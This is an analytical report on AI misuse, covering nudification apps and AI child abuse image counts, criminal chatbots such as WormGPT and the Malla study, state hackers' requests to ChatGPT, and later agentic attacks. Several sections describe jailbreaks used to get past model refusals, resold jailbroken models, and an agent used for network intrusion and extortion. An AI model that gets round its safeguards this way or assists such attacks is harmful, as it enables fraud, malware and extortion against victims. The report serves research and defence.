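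A platform that breaks these rules may have to pay $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters and opened a website for complaints, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, and publicised the website again in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The 48 hours begin only after a victim has learned of the picture and asked for its removal, and by then classmates may have saved it.

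Neither part of the act bans the undressing services themselves. In October 2025 ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The business had clearly survived, although this figure can't be compared directly with Graphika's 24 million, which counted visitors rather than visits and covered 34 providers.

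Lawyers and legislators have since taken action against the providers. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* describes how San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 websites and a New Jersey teenager sued the maker of an app that she says a classmate used on her photograph in 2023. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in 2026 to block the law. Masnick condemns both the apps and Grok but argues that the ban is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

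### What the newer counts measure

The IWF judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 to show realistic child sexual abuse. Girls made up 97% of the victims in the illegal AI images it assessed that year. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

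The NCMEC figures count reports connected to AI, including reports of images that may not be AI-generated. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and the total grew largely because the company searched data it had collected to train its models and reported the suspected abuse images it found.

Duplicates can also distort the numbers, since many people may report the same picture, or one person may post it at many web addresses. NCMEC's total for all kinds of abuse fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because it had begun to let companies combine reports about the same widely shared material. The drop therefore doesn't show that abuse fell by the same amount.

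The IWF's numbers depend on where people look. Its reports with criminal AI content rose 380% in 2024, but from a base of only 51. Members of the public made 78% of such reports in a six-month period that year, and almost all the material was on the open web, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *More people exposed to AI child sexual abuse images and videos* (2024). People who have read about AI fakes are more likely to recognise and report them. The IWF pointed out in 2023 that it could raise its figures by sending analysts to places where AI images were common, but they would then search less for other abuse.

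The increase in videos is harder to explain by reporting alone, because IWF analysts assess the material themselves and software that could produce realistic video became widely available between the two years. The share of videos in the most severe category, 65%, is also far above the 22% of still images in the 2023 forum study. Part of that difference may arise because the videos were found in many places, while the images came from a forum whose users preferred milder material.

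## What did criminals do with chatbots?

Criminals could use ChatGPT to produce text and code from the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022. Within a month, some were posting the results on underground forums, the websites where hackers and fraudsters trade tools, stolen data and advice. By the summer of 2023, sellers on these forums were also advertising chatbots supposedly made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT.

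### The first forum posts

*OPWNAI*, published by the security company Check Point on 6 January 2023, describes three cases. On 21 December 2022 a forum member called USDoD posted a program for encrypting files and said it was the first he had ever written. Another member thought the code looked like the output of OpenAI's software, and USDoD confirmed that the software had helped him finish it. On 29 December someone shared a program that searched a computer for 12 common types of file and sent copies to a server. On 31 December another member explained how to use ChatGPT to build an online market for illegal goods, and posted code that looked up cryptocurrency prices.

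These people said they used AI, which is fairly good evidence that they did, but there is no evidence of harm. Check Point examined the file-stealing program and confirmed that it did what its author claimed, but reported no victims and called the tools "pretty basic". The program sent the stolen files unencrypted, so outsiders might intercept them. USDoD's program needed corrections before anyone could use it as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

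Check Point concluded that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools could not program at all. Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) raised a similar concern about unskilled hackers gaining new abilities, and judged that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start". But USDoD was an established criminal who already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, and the chatbot gave him a skill he lacked. The person who wrote the file stealer had shared other malicious software before and seemed to know what he was doing.

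Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told SC Media that he had expected most of these uses, but not within two or three weeks. In some other early posts, forum members discussed making money without hacking, by selling short e-books written by ChatGPT or AI-generated art on the shopping site Etsy.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

ChatGPT refused openly criminal requests, and sellers soon offered chatbots that they said would accept them. In March 2023 a member of Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, announced that he was developing WormGPT, and released it in June. His advertisement promised that customers could do "all sorts of illegal stuff". He charged €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation, according to *Hype vs. Reality* by TrendAI, a brand of the security company Trend Micro.

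WormGPT became famous in July 2023. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with the security company SlashNext, asked it for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a false invoice. Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Kelley called the result "remarkably persuasive". This was one person's opinion of one email, and SlashNext had a commercial reason to describe the threat as serious, since Kelley (2023), in *WormGPT*, also invited readers to see a demonstration of the company's product for stopping such emails.

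Krebs then interviewed WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said about 200 customers had paid. He said the service used GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" apart from a large dataset. He had begun to block requests about ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. But in late July he was still telling forum members that it could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

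Krebs published the interview, with the programmer's name, on 8 August 2023, and sales of WormGPT stopped the same day. The developer blamed media attention, which is plausible given the timing. In his closing statement, he also said that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT, according to *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study by Sophos, another security company. One customer complained that his licence had stopped working, and others alleged that the project had been a scam. TrendAI thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums.

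There is less evidence that FraudGPT existed as described. Netenrich, also a security company, based its account, *FraudGPT*, on the seller's promotional material. The seller began advertising the tool on Telegram on 22 July 2023, promising malicious code, fake web pages and "undetectable malware". Netenrich's account gives prices from $200 a month to $1,700 a year and repeats the seller's claim of more than 3,000 confirmed sales or reviews.

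TrendAI found FraudGPT on sale for $90 a month on a Telegram channel that also offered DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, but it saw no proof that any of them worked. It doubted that one group could have developed four language models at once, since even one would take months. The services more likely passed customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. By the end of August the channel had removed all four offers. The following May, SecurityWeek (2024) reported that Trend Micro still counted FraudGPT among the services that made many claims and offered little proof.

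### What researchers got when they tried to buy

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined this market most closely. Its title is the researchers' abbreviation for malicious applications of language models. The team, from Indiana University, used 145 search terms to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised a chatbot for crime. These 25 listings offered 14 different services and came from 11 sellers, one of whom posted 11 of the listings.

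The researchers obtained nine of the services by buying them or asking for a free sample. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to sell. The study therefore did not test the two services that had caused most of the alarm, and its results do not show how well they worked.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people publish chatbots built on other companies' models. They counted a chatbot as malicious if a filtering program flagged its public description as suspicious and it gave at least one usable answer when they sent it the same harmful request three times. Of these, 184 could produce malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails (which try to trick people into handing over passwords or money), and 31 could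 create phishing websites.

Nearly all of these products were another company's model under a new name. Of the free chatbots, 180 used OpenAI's models, 16 used Anthropic's, and only two used an open-weight model. Six of the paid services also used OpenAI's models, and a seventh probably used a modified version of Llama 2. Some sellers added a jailbreak, while others chose older OpenAI models that had been trained less to refuse requests. When OpenAI retired those older models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working.

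Unlike people who made sexual images of children, the makers of criminal chatbots mostly chose hosted models, which were still better at text. Customers might also feel safer, because OpenAI would see the seller's account instead of theirs. TrendAI noted that Evil-GPT might have been a bargain at $10 if it came with a working jailbreak and access to OpenAI that nobody could link to the buyer.

The free chatbots on FlowGPT were used an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues saw this as a sign of alarming misuse. The figures show that people wanted chatbots without restrictions, but not why. Many users may have been curious or interested in sexual conversation rather than crime.

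### What the services cost and earned

The most expensive service, BLACKHATGPT, cost $199 a month. Lin and colleagues compared this with the $399 price of a conventional worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and concluded that the chatbots were a cheaper source of malicious code. The comparison is weak because the worm was a finished product, while a chatbot subscriber still had to turn its answers into a working program. Two months of BLACKHATGPT also cost almost as much as the worm, and the researchers who paid for it received nothing.

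Lin and colleagues could look up WormGPT's income because it used two cryptocurrency addresses whose transactions are public. They counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which they valued at $28,325. That figure may be too high, because they also give the amounts as 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which together were worth only about $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's exchange rates. But the addresses may not have received every payment, since WormGPT had already gone on sale in June.

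Even the higher figure is modest for a project with several programmers. It also makes FraudGPT's advertised success hard to believe. If 3,000 customers had each paid $90 for a single month, its seller would have taken in $270,000, more than nine times what the researchers traced to the better-known WormGPT.

The last payment to WormGPT's addresses came five weeks after its developer announced the closure, and its online shop was still open in June 2024. If the researchers ordered after the closure, that could explain why nothing arrived, but someone was still accepting payment.

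### How good was the output?

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services with 31 harmful requests, repeating each three times. They checked whether the resulting code compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a program without finding errors. They also checked whether the emails were easy to read and passed a spam filter.

| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it | Code requests whose answer compiled | Email requests whose answer was readable and passed the filter |
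|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Older OpenAI model (inferred) | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Older OpenAI model | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Older OpenAI model | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak; model not identified | 29% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Modified Llama 2 (inferred) | 21% | 13% |
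| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak; model not identified | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at everything, while DarkGPT was among the best at writing code and charged less than two cents a message. EscapeGPT and XXXGPT performed very differently even though both apparently used GPT-3.5, so the jailbreaks their sellers added seem to have mattered more than the model in that case. Lin and colleagues found that jailbreaks anyone could copy from the internet gave very similar results to the paid services.

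Most of the code that compiled also passed VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Two security professionals looked at 30 such samples and found that 26 had a malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser data. Even with a program that compiles and passes this one check, an attacker still has to get it onto a victim's computer, run it there unnoticed, and collect something worth having.

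Lin and colleagues ran a stricter test. They asked the services for exploits, programs that take advantage of a specific flaw in other software, and set up a system with two known flaws as a target. Of the 50 exploits they received, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. In a set of 39 exploits, seven worked on a training website deliberately built with simple weaknesses. The services could therefore reproduce textbook attacks but not adapt them to a real product.

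The phishing material was also unimpressive. In an online survey, 83 American adults recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbots' emails more often demanded urgent action on an account, which made people suspicious, while the older ones tended to start a conversation or refer to an attached document.

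This result applies to the services' default style, and a criminal could have asked for something subtler. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing and were suspicious enough to reject more than a third of the genuine emails. The older phishing emails came from a security company's published examples, which may have been better than average. The survey left out sender and web addresses, which often reveal a fraud.

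Finally, the researchers looked for their samples in the real world. Nobody had previously submitted the same malicious code to VirusTotal, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled what the services had produced. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a chatbot words its answer differently each time, and the kind of search the researchers used can miss a program if a single character has changed.

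### A growing market or a fad?

Lin and colleagues described a fast-growing market. Listings rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023, several services attracted good reviews, and new ones were still appearing in June 2024. Sophos reached a different conclusion in November 2023 after reading the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS and the English-language Breach Forums and Hack Forums. On two of the four, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, and almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

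Many of the posts Sophos found offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or copies of jailbreaks that were already public. Sophos also identified ten services similar to WormGPT, but forum members often ignored the sellers or accused them of fraud. One member tried a demonstration of XXXGPT, which refused his request. This is consistent with XXXGPT's last place in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The administrator of XSS set up a GPT-3.5 chatbot for members, and one of them got the reply that they should learn ethical hacking instead.

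Some experienced criminals also worried that Microsoft or the police could read what they typed into ChatGPT, or that antivirus programs would recognise machine-written code. Members of Exploit and XSS mostly discussed what AI might do later. Less skilled members of the two English-language forums experimented, but often could not get past ChatGPT's refusals or understand the errors in the code it gave them. An XSS member who showed off a scheme for spreading malware, made with ChatGPT's help, posted screenshots that included his full name and apparently his face.

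The two accounts are largely compatible because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues counted products for sale, while Sophos looked at how much criminals talked about AI and what they thought of it. A market can grow from 2 listings to 12 in a summer and still be tiny. Fraud is also consistent with growth, since publicity and inexperienced buyers attract swindlers. How many buyers got something useful remains in dispute. Good reviews are doubtful evidence because sellers on a criminal market can easily write their own, but the tests show that a few of the services worked to some extent.

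Both studies also indicate that a customer could get much the same from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Sales of special chatbots are therefore a poor measure of how much criminals used AI. TrendAI found one sign of less visible use in April 2023, when the maker of GoMailPro, a program popular with spammers, said he had built ChatGPT into it for drafting messages. Spammers who only wanted ordinary-looking messages didn't need a jailbreak and had no reason to discuss their use of ChatGPT on a forum.

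### The forums since 2023

About a year later, Sophos returned to the forums and found only three new services of this kind. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports that the download link for one of them did not work. A prominent Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. A few criminals had started using AI to send bulk email, gather public information about people, and sort through stolen data. Sophos found nobody using it to develop new exploits or malware.

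TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, from 2024, also concludes that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes shops still selling three versions of WormGPT, from "original" to "ultimate", after its creator had announced the end of the project. Later products with the same name ran on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight French model, according to Information Security Buzz.

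*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of the forums. The researchers collected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained words such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt", sorted them by topic with software, and read more than 3,000 closely. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024. Much of it was people asking for free access, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots to learn hacking or write working tools. Jailbreaks for the mainstream models became harder to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within days.

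Criminals who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful, mainly for routine code that was not specifically criminal. Beginners were usually better off with the ready-made attack tools that had circulated on the forums for years. AI made more difference to schemes that earn very little per attempt, which resemble the e-books and Etsy pictures of January 2023 more than the malware that made headlines. These schemes included filling websites with text to collect advertising money, running social media bots, and romance fraud. One forum member described answering targets in a cloned voice and, in a few cases, appearing on a live video call with a fake face.

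The sorting software was unreliable, leaving 44% of threads unclassified on a set of boards known to be about AI. The forums also provide little evidence about professional gangs. Hughes and colleagues concede that people who succeeded with AI might keep quiet. But they argue that sellers of hacking tools would gain customers and status by showing such results, so large gains should have produced more evidence. This argument is reasonable for people who sell on forums but weaker for those who keep their tools to themselves.

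When Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026, they found that many forum members had started using Anthropic's Claude for programming, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who did finish a program often found that nobody would pay for it. Scammers had switched from selling fake criminal chatbots to selling fake access to Claude.

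Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts up to April 2026, also describes AI as a prominent topic on the forums by then. Since January, more criminals had been advertising for specialists who could use AI for them. Sophos did not verify the tools on offer, and some of the claims look doubtful. One forum administrator announced a program for hiding malware from security software, which he said he had refined with Claude, but his announcement used almost the same words as someone else's post on X the day before.

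Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, reported the sharpest increase. It counted 38 posts offering AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online (2026). A single seller can post many times, as one did in 2023, so the count doesn't show how many products or customers there were. WormGPT was the leading name among the criminal chatbots on sale, but several unrelated operators used the name, and some took buyers' money and delivered nothing.

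Security companies disagree about how much of this activity reaches actual attacks. Intel 471's *2026 Cyber Threat Trends & Outlook Report* (2026) calls AI "an accelerator, not the engine" of crime for profit in 2025. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that AI speeds up attacks without creating new types, though it describes a ransomware operator who used AI agents to work on evading security software.

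Flashpoint (2026), another security company, argues that criminals now run modified models on their own computers and so no longer need to buy access or ask for help on forums. If so, a quiet forum could mean that criminals are using AI more competently, and the studies of forum posts would miss much of what they do. Those studies can't test this claim, but Hughes and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2025, forum members considered offline models slower and much less capable than hosted ones, so anyone who switched to them for privacy would have had worse performance.

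## What did state-backed hackers ask the models to do?

Hackers who work for governments have little reason to advertise on criminal forums, so the studies of forum posts reveal little about them. The first detailed account of their use of chatbots came on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that they had found five state-backed groups using OpenAI's services and had closed the accounts they identified. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's work on hacking threats, said this was "one of the first, if not the first" such disclosures by an AI company, according to Arab News' *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools* (2024).

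### The five groups and their requests

Microsoft names the hacking groups it tracks after weather: Blizzard for Russian groups, Sleet for North Korean, Sandstorm for Iranian and Typhoon for Chinese. Other security companies have their own names for largely the same groups. The table combines Microsoft's published descriptions with those in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

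| Group | Other names | What it was known for | What it asked the models for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Fancy Bear, APT28 | A military intelligence unit that spied on governments, defence, transport and energy, especially in connection with the war in Ukraine | Explanations of satellite communication and radar imaging; help with basic scripts, such as handling files |
| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Kimsuky | Emails to experts on North Korea from senders posing as universities and charities | Names of defence experts and think tanks; drafts probably meant for phishing; explanations of known software flaws; basic scripts |
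| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Links to the Revolutionary Guard; malware spread through deceptive messages and infected websites | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Aquatic Panda | Spying on governments, universities and companies, mainly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; messages to win over targets; commands for use inside a hacked system |
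| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Maverick Panda, APT4 | Attacks on US defence contractors, government agencies and makers of encryption technology | Facts about intelligence agencies and prominent people; translation of technical papers; corrections to code; ways to hide programs on a computer |

Many of the requests fit the work that a group was already doing. Emerald Sleet wanted experts to reply with their views on foreign policy, so it asked for help finding suitable people and writing messages that each of them would find plausible. It also asked about "Follina", a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft support tool. An explanation of a known flaw is mainly useful for attacking computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

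Crimson Sandstorm's requests were the most openly hostile. The group asked for phishing emails, including one posing as a message from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also asked how to turn off antivirus software through Windows settings. Microsoft said the group was "attempting" to get help with code that would evade detection, but did not report whether it got any.

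Other requests looked harmless. Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine rather than to hacking, and it compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine queries. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Reuters that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user".

### How the companies identified the groups

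Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 threat actors (people or groups that plan or carry out attacks), 160 of which it counted as state actors. It knew some of the online identities and servers that each group used from earlier attacks. Microsoft collected data on activity from these sources and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its own services and close the accounts.

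Suppose Emerald Sleet had sent phishing emails from a particular server, and someone later used that server to log in to ChatGPT. Microsoft would know whose server it was, and OpenAI would know what the person had asked. The companies would need both sets of records to link the requests to the group.

The main weakness is the reliance on Microsoft's earlier attribution. If Microsoft had wrongly linked a server to Emerald Sleet, the ChatGPT account would be wrongly linked to the group too. Outsiders couldn't check this because the companies published none of the technical details linking accounts to groups. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "groundless smears" but didn't offer another explanation for the accounts.

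The method also works only on groups careless enough to use infrastructure Microsoft recognises, so hackers who signed up under a false name from a new computer could have escaped it. Microsoft described the five groups as a sample of the activity it had seen, chosen because they illustrated the techniques well, so they may not be typical of state hackers.

The announcement gave even less detail about scale, and Burt and Rotsted would not tell Reuters how much activity there had been or how many accounts they had suspended, Arab News reported. The companies gave a date only for Salmon Typhoon, which they said had used the models "throughout 2023". They mentioned one refusal, when the model declined to help Salmon Typhoon with potentially malicious code. They didn't say how many similar requests the models had answered, so the refusal doesn't show how well the safeguards worked. They also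 didn't report whether anyone had sent the phishing emails or run the scripts.

AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* reports that Microsoft found more than 200 cases in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake online content, over ten times the number it saw in 2023. That count covers online deception, and there is still no comparable figure for hackers' requests to chatbots.

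### A shared vocabulary for the requests

Microsoft sorted the requests into categories that it hoped to add to MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the list so that security teams across companies can describe the same behaviour in the same terms. The list groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as gathering information about a target or getting into its network. An entry typically describes the technique, lists groups that have used it, and explains how to prevent and detect it. MITRE also keeps a related list, ATLAS, for threats to AI systems.

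Scripting was the only category that Microsoft assigned to all five groups. Four used the models for reconnaissance (research on targets or technology) and three for social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away). The category names can make a request sound more advanced than it was. For instance, "LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion" included Crimson Sandstorm's questions about switching off antivirus software.

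An appendix to Microsoft's account lists nine categories of misuse, but only five appear in its descriptions of the groups. The other four, which include crafting malicious payloads and bypassing security features such as two-factor authentication, came from what Microsoft called "other potential misuse". The full list is therefore a poor summary of what the five groups did in 2023.

On 25 March 2026, more than two years later, MITRE created an entry for one such use, asking a chatbot about possible targets. One of the two examples in *Query Public AI Services* (2026) is Emerald Sleet's search for think tanks and experts. According to the entry, organisations cannot easily prevent or detect this technique because it happens outside their view. For example, a think tank that receives a phishing email can't see that the hacker first asked a chatbot who works there.

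### Was the help "limited" and "incremental"?

OpenAI concluded that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely.

The companies had better evidence than anyone else outside the groups, since they could read the requests. OpenAI said the requests were consistent with earlier tests, in which it and outside security experts had assessed how useful GPT-4 would be to an attacker. Tests of the model's abilities and records of what real hackers wanted from it are different kinds of evidence, so they support each other to some extent. But OpenAI was responsible for both, and it had an obvious interest in finding that its product was not dangerous.

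Microsoft's interests were more mixed. Its stake in OpenAI's reputation could have given it a reason to play down the threat, but it also sold security products, and a seller of those might prefer to exaggerate it. Its announcement promoted an AI assistant for defenders. In Bajak's *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (2024), the security specialist Gary McGraw accused the company of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". It isn't obvious, then, which way commercial interest would have biased the conclusion.

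A more serious limitation is that the companies saw only part of what the hackers did. Bajak noted that every case involved models the two companies owned. If Charcoal Typhoon had also downloaded LLaMA, neither company would have had a record of its requests. The companies also saw little of what happened after the model answered, so hackers could have used ChatGPT's drafts in an attack without Microsoft noticing.

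No one measured how much time the groups saved. Most of what they asked for was available elsewhere, which supports the word "incremental", but a quick translation or a repaired script can still be valuable to people who need many of them. The conclusion also applied only to the models of the time. Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer at AT&T, told Bajak that language models might pose no obvious immediate threat but would eventually become one of the most powerful offensive weapons a state's military had.

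### What the same kinds of hackers were doing in 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft published a longer account of how attackers use AI, and much of it resembled what was seen in 2023. Attackers still mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, such as phishing drafts, translations and scripts, and people still chose the targets and decided when to attack. The similarity is partly due to Microsoft's use of old evidence. Its example of research on software flaws was Emerald Sleet's question about Follina, which it had already described in 2024.

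The biggest addition was a North Korean scheme to get people hired for remote IT jobs under false identities. Microsoft calls the group behind much of it Jasper Sleet. Its members asked AI tools for names that suited an invented person's background, and for summaries of the skills in job advertisements, which they used to tailor their CVs. They used a face-swapping app to put North Korean workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used chatbots to answer colleagues' messages and write code, though the work itself might be genuine. Microsoft had disrupted thousands of accounts connected with such workers. It withheld figures of this kind in 2024.

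Another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, used AI to write and revise malware, and bypassed a model's safeguards to produce new malicious code. Some of the evidence for AI-written malware comes from the code, which contained green tick emojis and chatty comments about what the program was doing. This is weaker evidence than a provider's log, since a human programmer can also write chatty comments. Coral Sleet also used AI agents to help build fake company websites, set up servers and test its programs. Microsoft said in March that it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, partly because the agents were unreliable.

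By October, some North Korean groups were using AI in nearly everything they did, though Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that the extent varied between groups. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that Microsoft placed Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet and a third group at the top of a four-stage scale, meaning they used AI throughout their work. Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group in the 2024 disclosure, was only at the second stage. Another group, Onyx Sleet, had made more than 100 bait files for phishing emails, and the files' metadata showed that it produced dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft still judged that people were directing the operations.

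The clearest break with 2023 is Artex, a program released in July 2026 whose AI agents carry out an attack after a user sets a goal. The agents can go from studying a target to gaining lasting, privileged access within minutes. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that two Chinese state groups were using it to explore networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications, and that two North Korean groups had started using it. Artex relies on existing techniques, so Microsoft's 2024 finding that AI had not produced new ones would still apply. But Artex can choose and run the next step, whereas Charcoal Typhoon had to ask a chatbot for commands and run them itself. Forest Blizzard has also moved beyond asking for help with scripts. MITRE lists malware from the group that can query a language model for commands to run on an infected computer.

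State hackers have also begun to use models that no provider can monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (10 August 2026) reported that the security company Genians had found evidence of Emerald Sleet setting up AI models on its own systems. After months of analysing logs from servers that the group used to control its attacks, Genians found three programs for running downloaded models, and signs that the group had connected one of them to a collection of its own documents. Such a system could help the group search stolen files. Genians found no sign that the group was training models, and judged that the group was still learning how to build existing ones into its attacks.

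The logs also showed the group using ChatGPT. Someone typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the translation into the chatbot. The question resembles what Crimson Sandstorm asked in 2023, but this evidence came from the attackers' side, and Genians could see activity on both hosted and local models.

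Microsoft and OpenAI matched accounts to known servers in 2024, but that method doesn't work on models that hackers run themselves. AI could also make the groups harder to tell apart. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes a Chinese spying group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, and warns that linking attacks by their shared characteristics may become much more difficult.

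## How much did AI add to what attackers could do?

Security researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Suppose a fraudster steals $10,000 over the phone with a cloned voice, and would have stolen $8,000 using his own voice and blaming a bad connection. The case would appear in a database as a $10,000 AI fraud, but the uplift is $2,000.

Case reports rarely show how much AI added, because nobody observes what the attacker would have done without it. A provider's log shows that someone asked for a script, but not whether they could have written it themselves or found it with a search engine. A few cases allow a partial comparison. The propaganda site DCWeekly published articles before and after it adopted a language model, and the Arup employee in Hong Kong distrusted a written message but paid after a fake video meeting.

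Experiments can better measure how much AI adds to what people can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which researchers randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with the internet only. Both groups had eight weeks for the same five laboratory tasks. Because assignment was random, the internet-only group shows roughly what the other group would have achieved without the models. Nobody can run such a trial on practising fraudsters or spies, so estimates of how much AI helps in real crimes depend on judgement.

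### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker works, and scale is how many targets they can handle or how much material they can produce. Depth is how far they can get with each target, including whether they can do things they couldn't do before. An attacker can gain a lot in one of these and nothing in another.

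In propaganda, AI usually adds scale. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. But DCWeekly published more than twice as many in eight months of 2023, most of them before it used AI, because copying articles is also quick. The agency also turned single stories into versions with opposite political slants for different countries, which can't easily be done by copying. That is a gain in depth, but it seems to have achieved little, since Anthropic found hardly any response from real readers.

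A fraud case from April 2026 shows a clearer gain in scale. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed members. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone who typed one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the company would have needed about 350 people to do this by hand, and would probably have run a smaller fraud. AI added less depth, since the company still recruited real people for live video calls, which Claude couldn't make. It also mixed their profiles in with the fake ones to make the apps look genuine.

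One hacker gained in all three ways in the summer of 2025. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that he may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched thousands of possible entry points, advised him during live break-ins, and read stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. He demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000.

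Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many organisations this man could have attacked in a month without the agent. He also gave the agent written instructions on the methods he preferred, so he wasn't a beginner.

### Cheaper crimes and new offenders in 2023

In the 2023 cases, criminals and propagandists did little with AI that they couldn't already do without it. Fraudsters had posed as grandchildren for years, and content farms had paid people to write or copy articles. OpenAI thought its models gave state hackers only "limited, incremental" help, and the chatbots sold to criminals did little that a jailbroken ChatGPT couldn't. AI mostly made old methods cheaper, as with the thousand emails for 40 cents, and made them available to people who had lacked the language skills, money or patience to use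 them.

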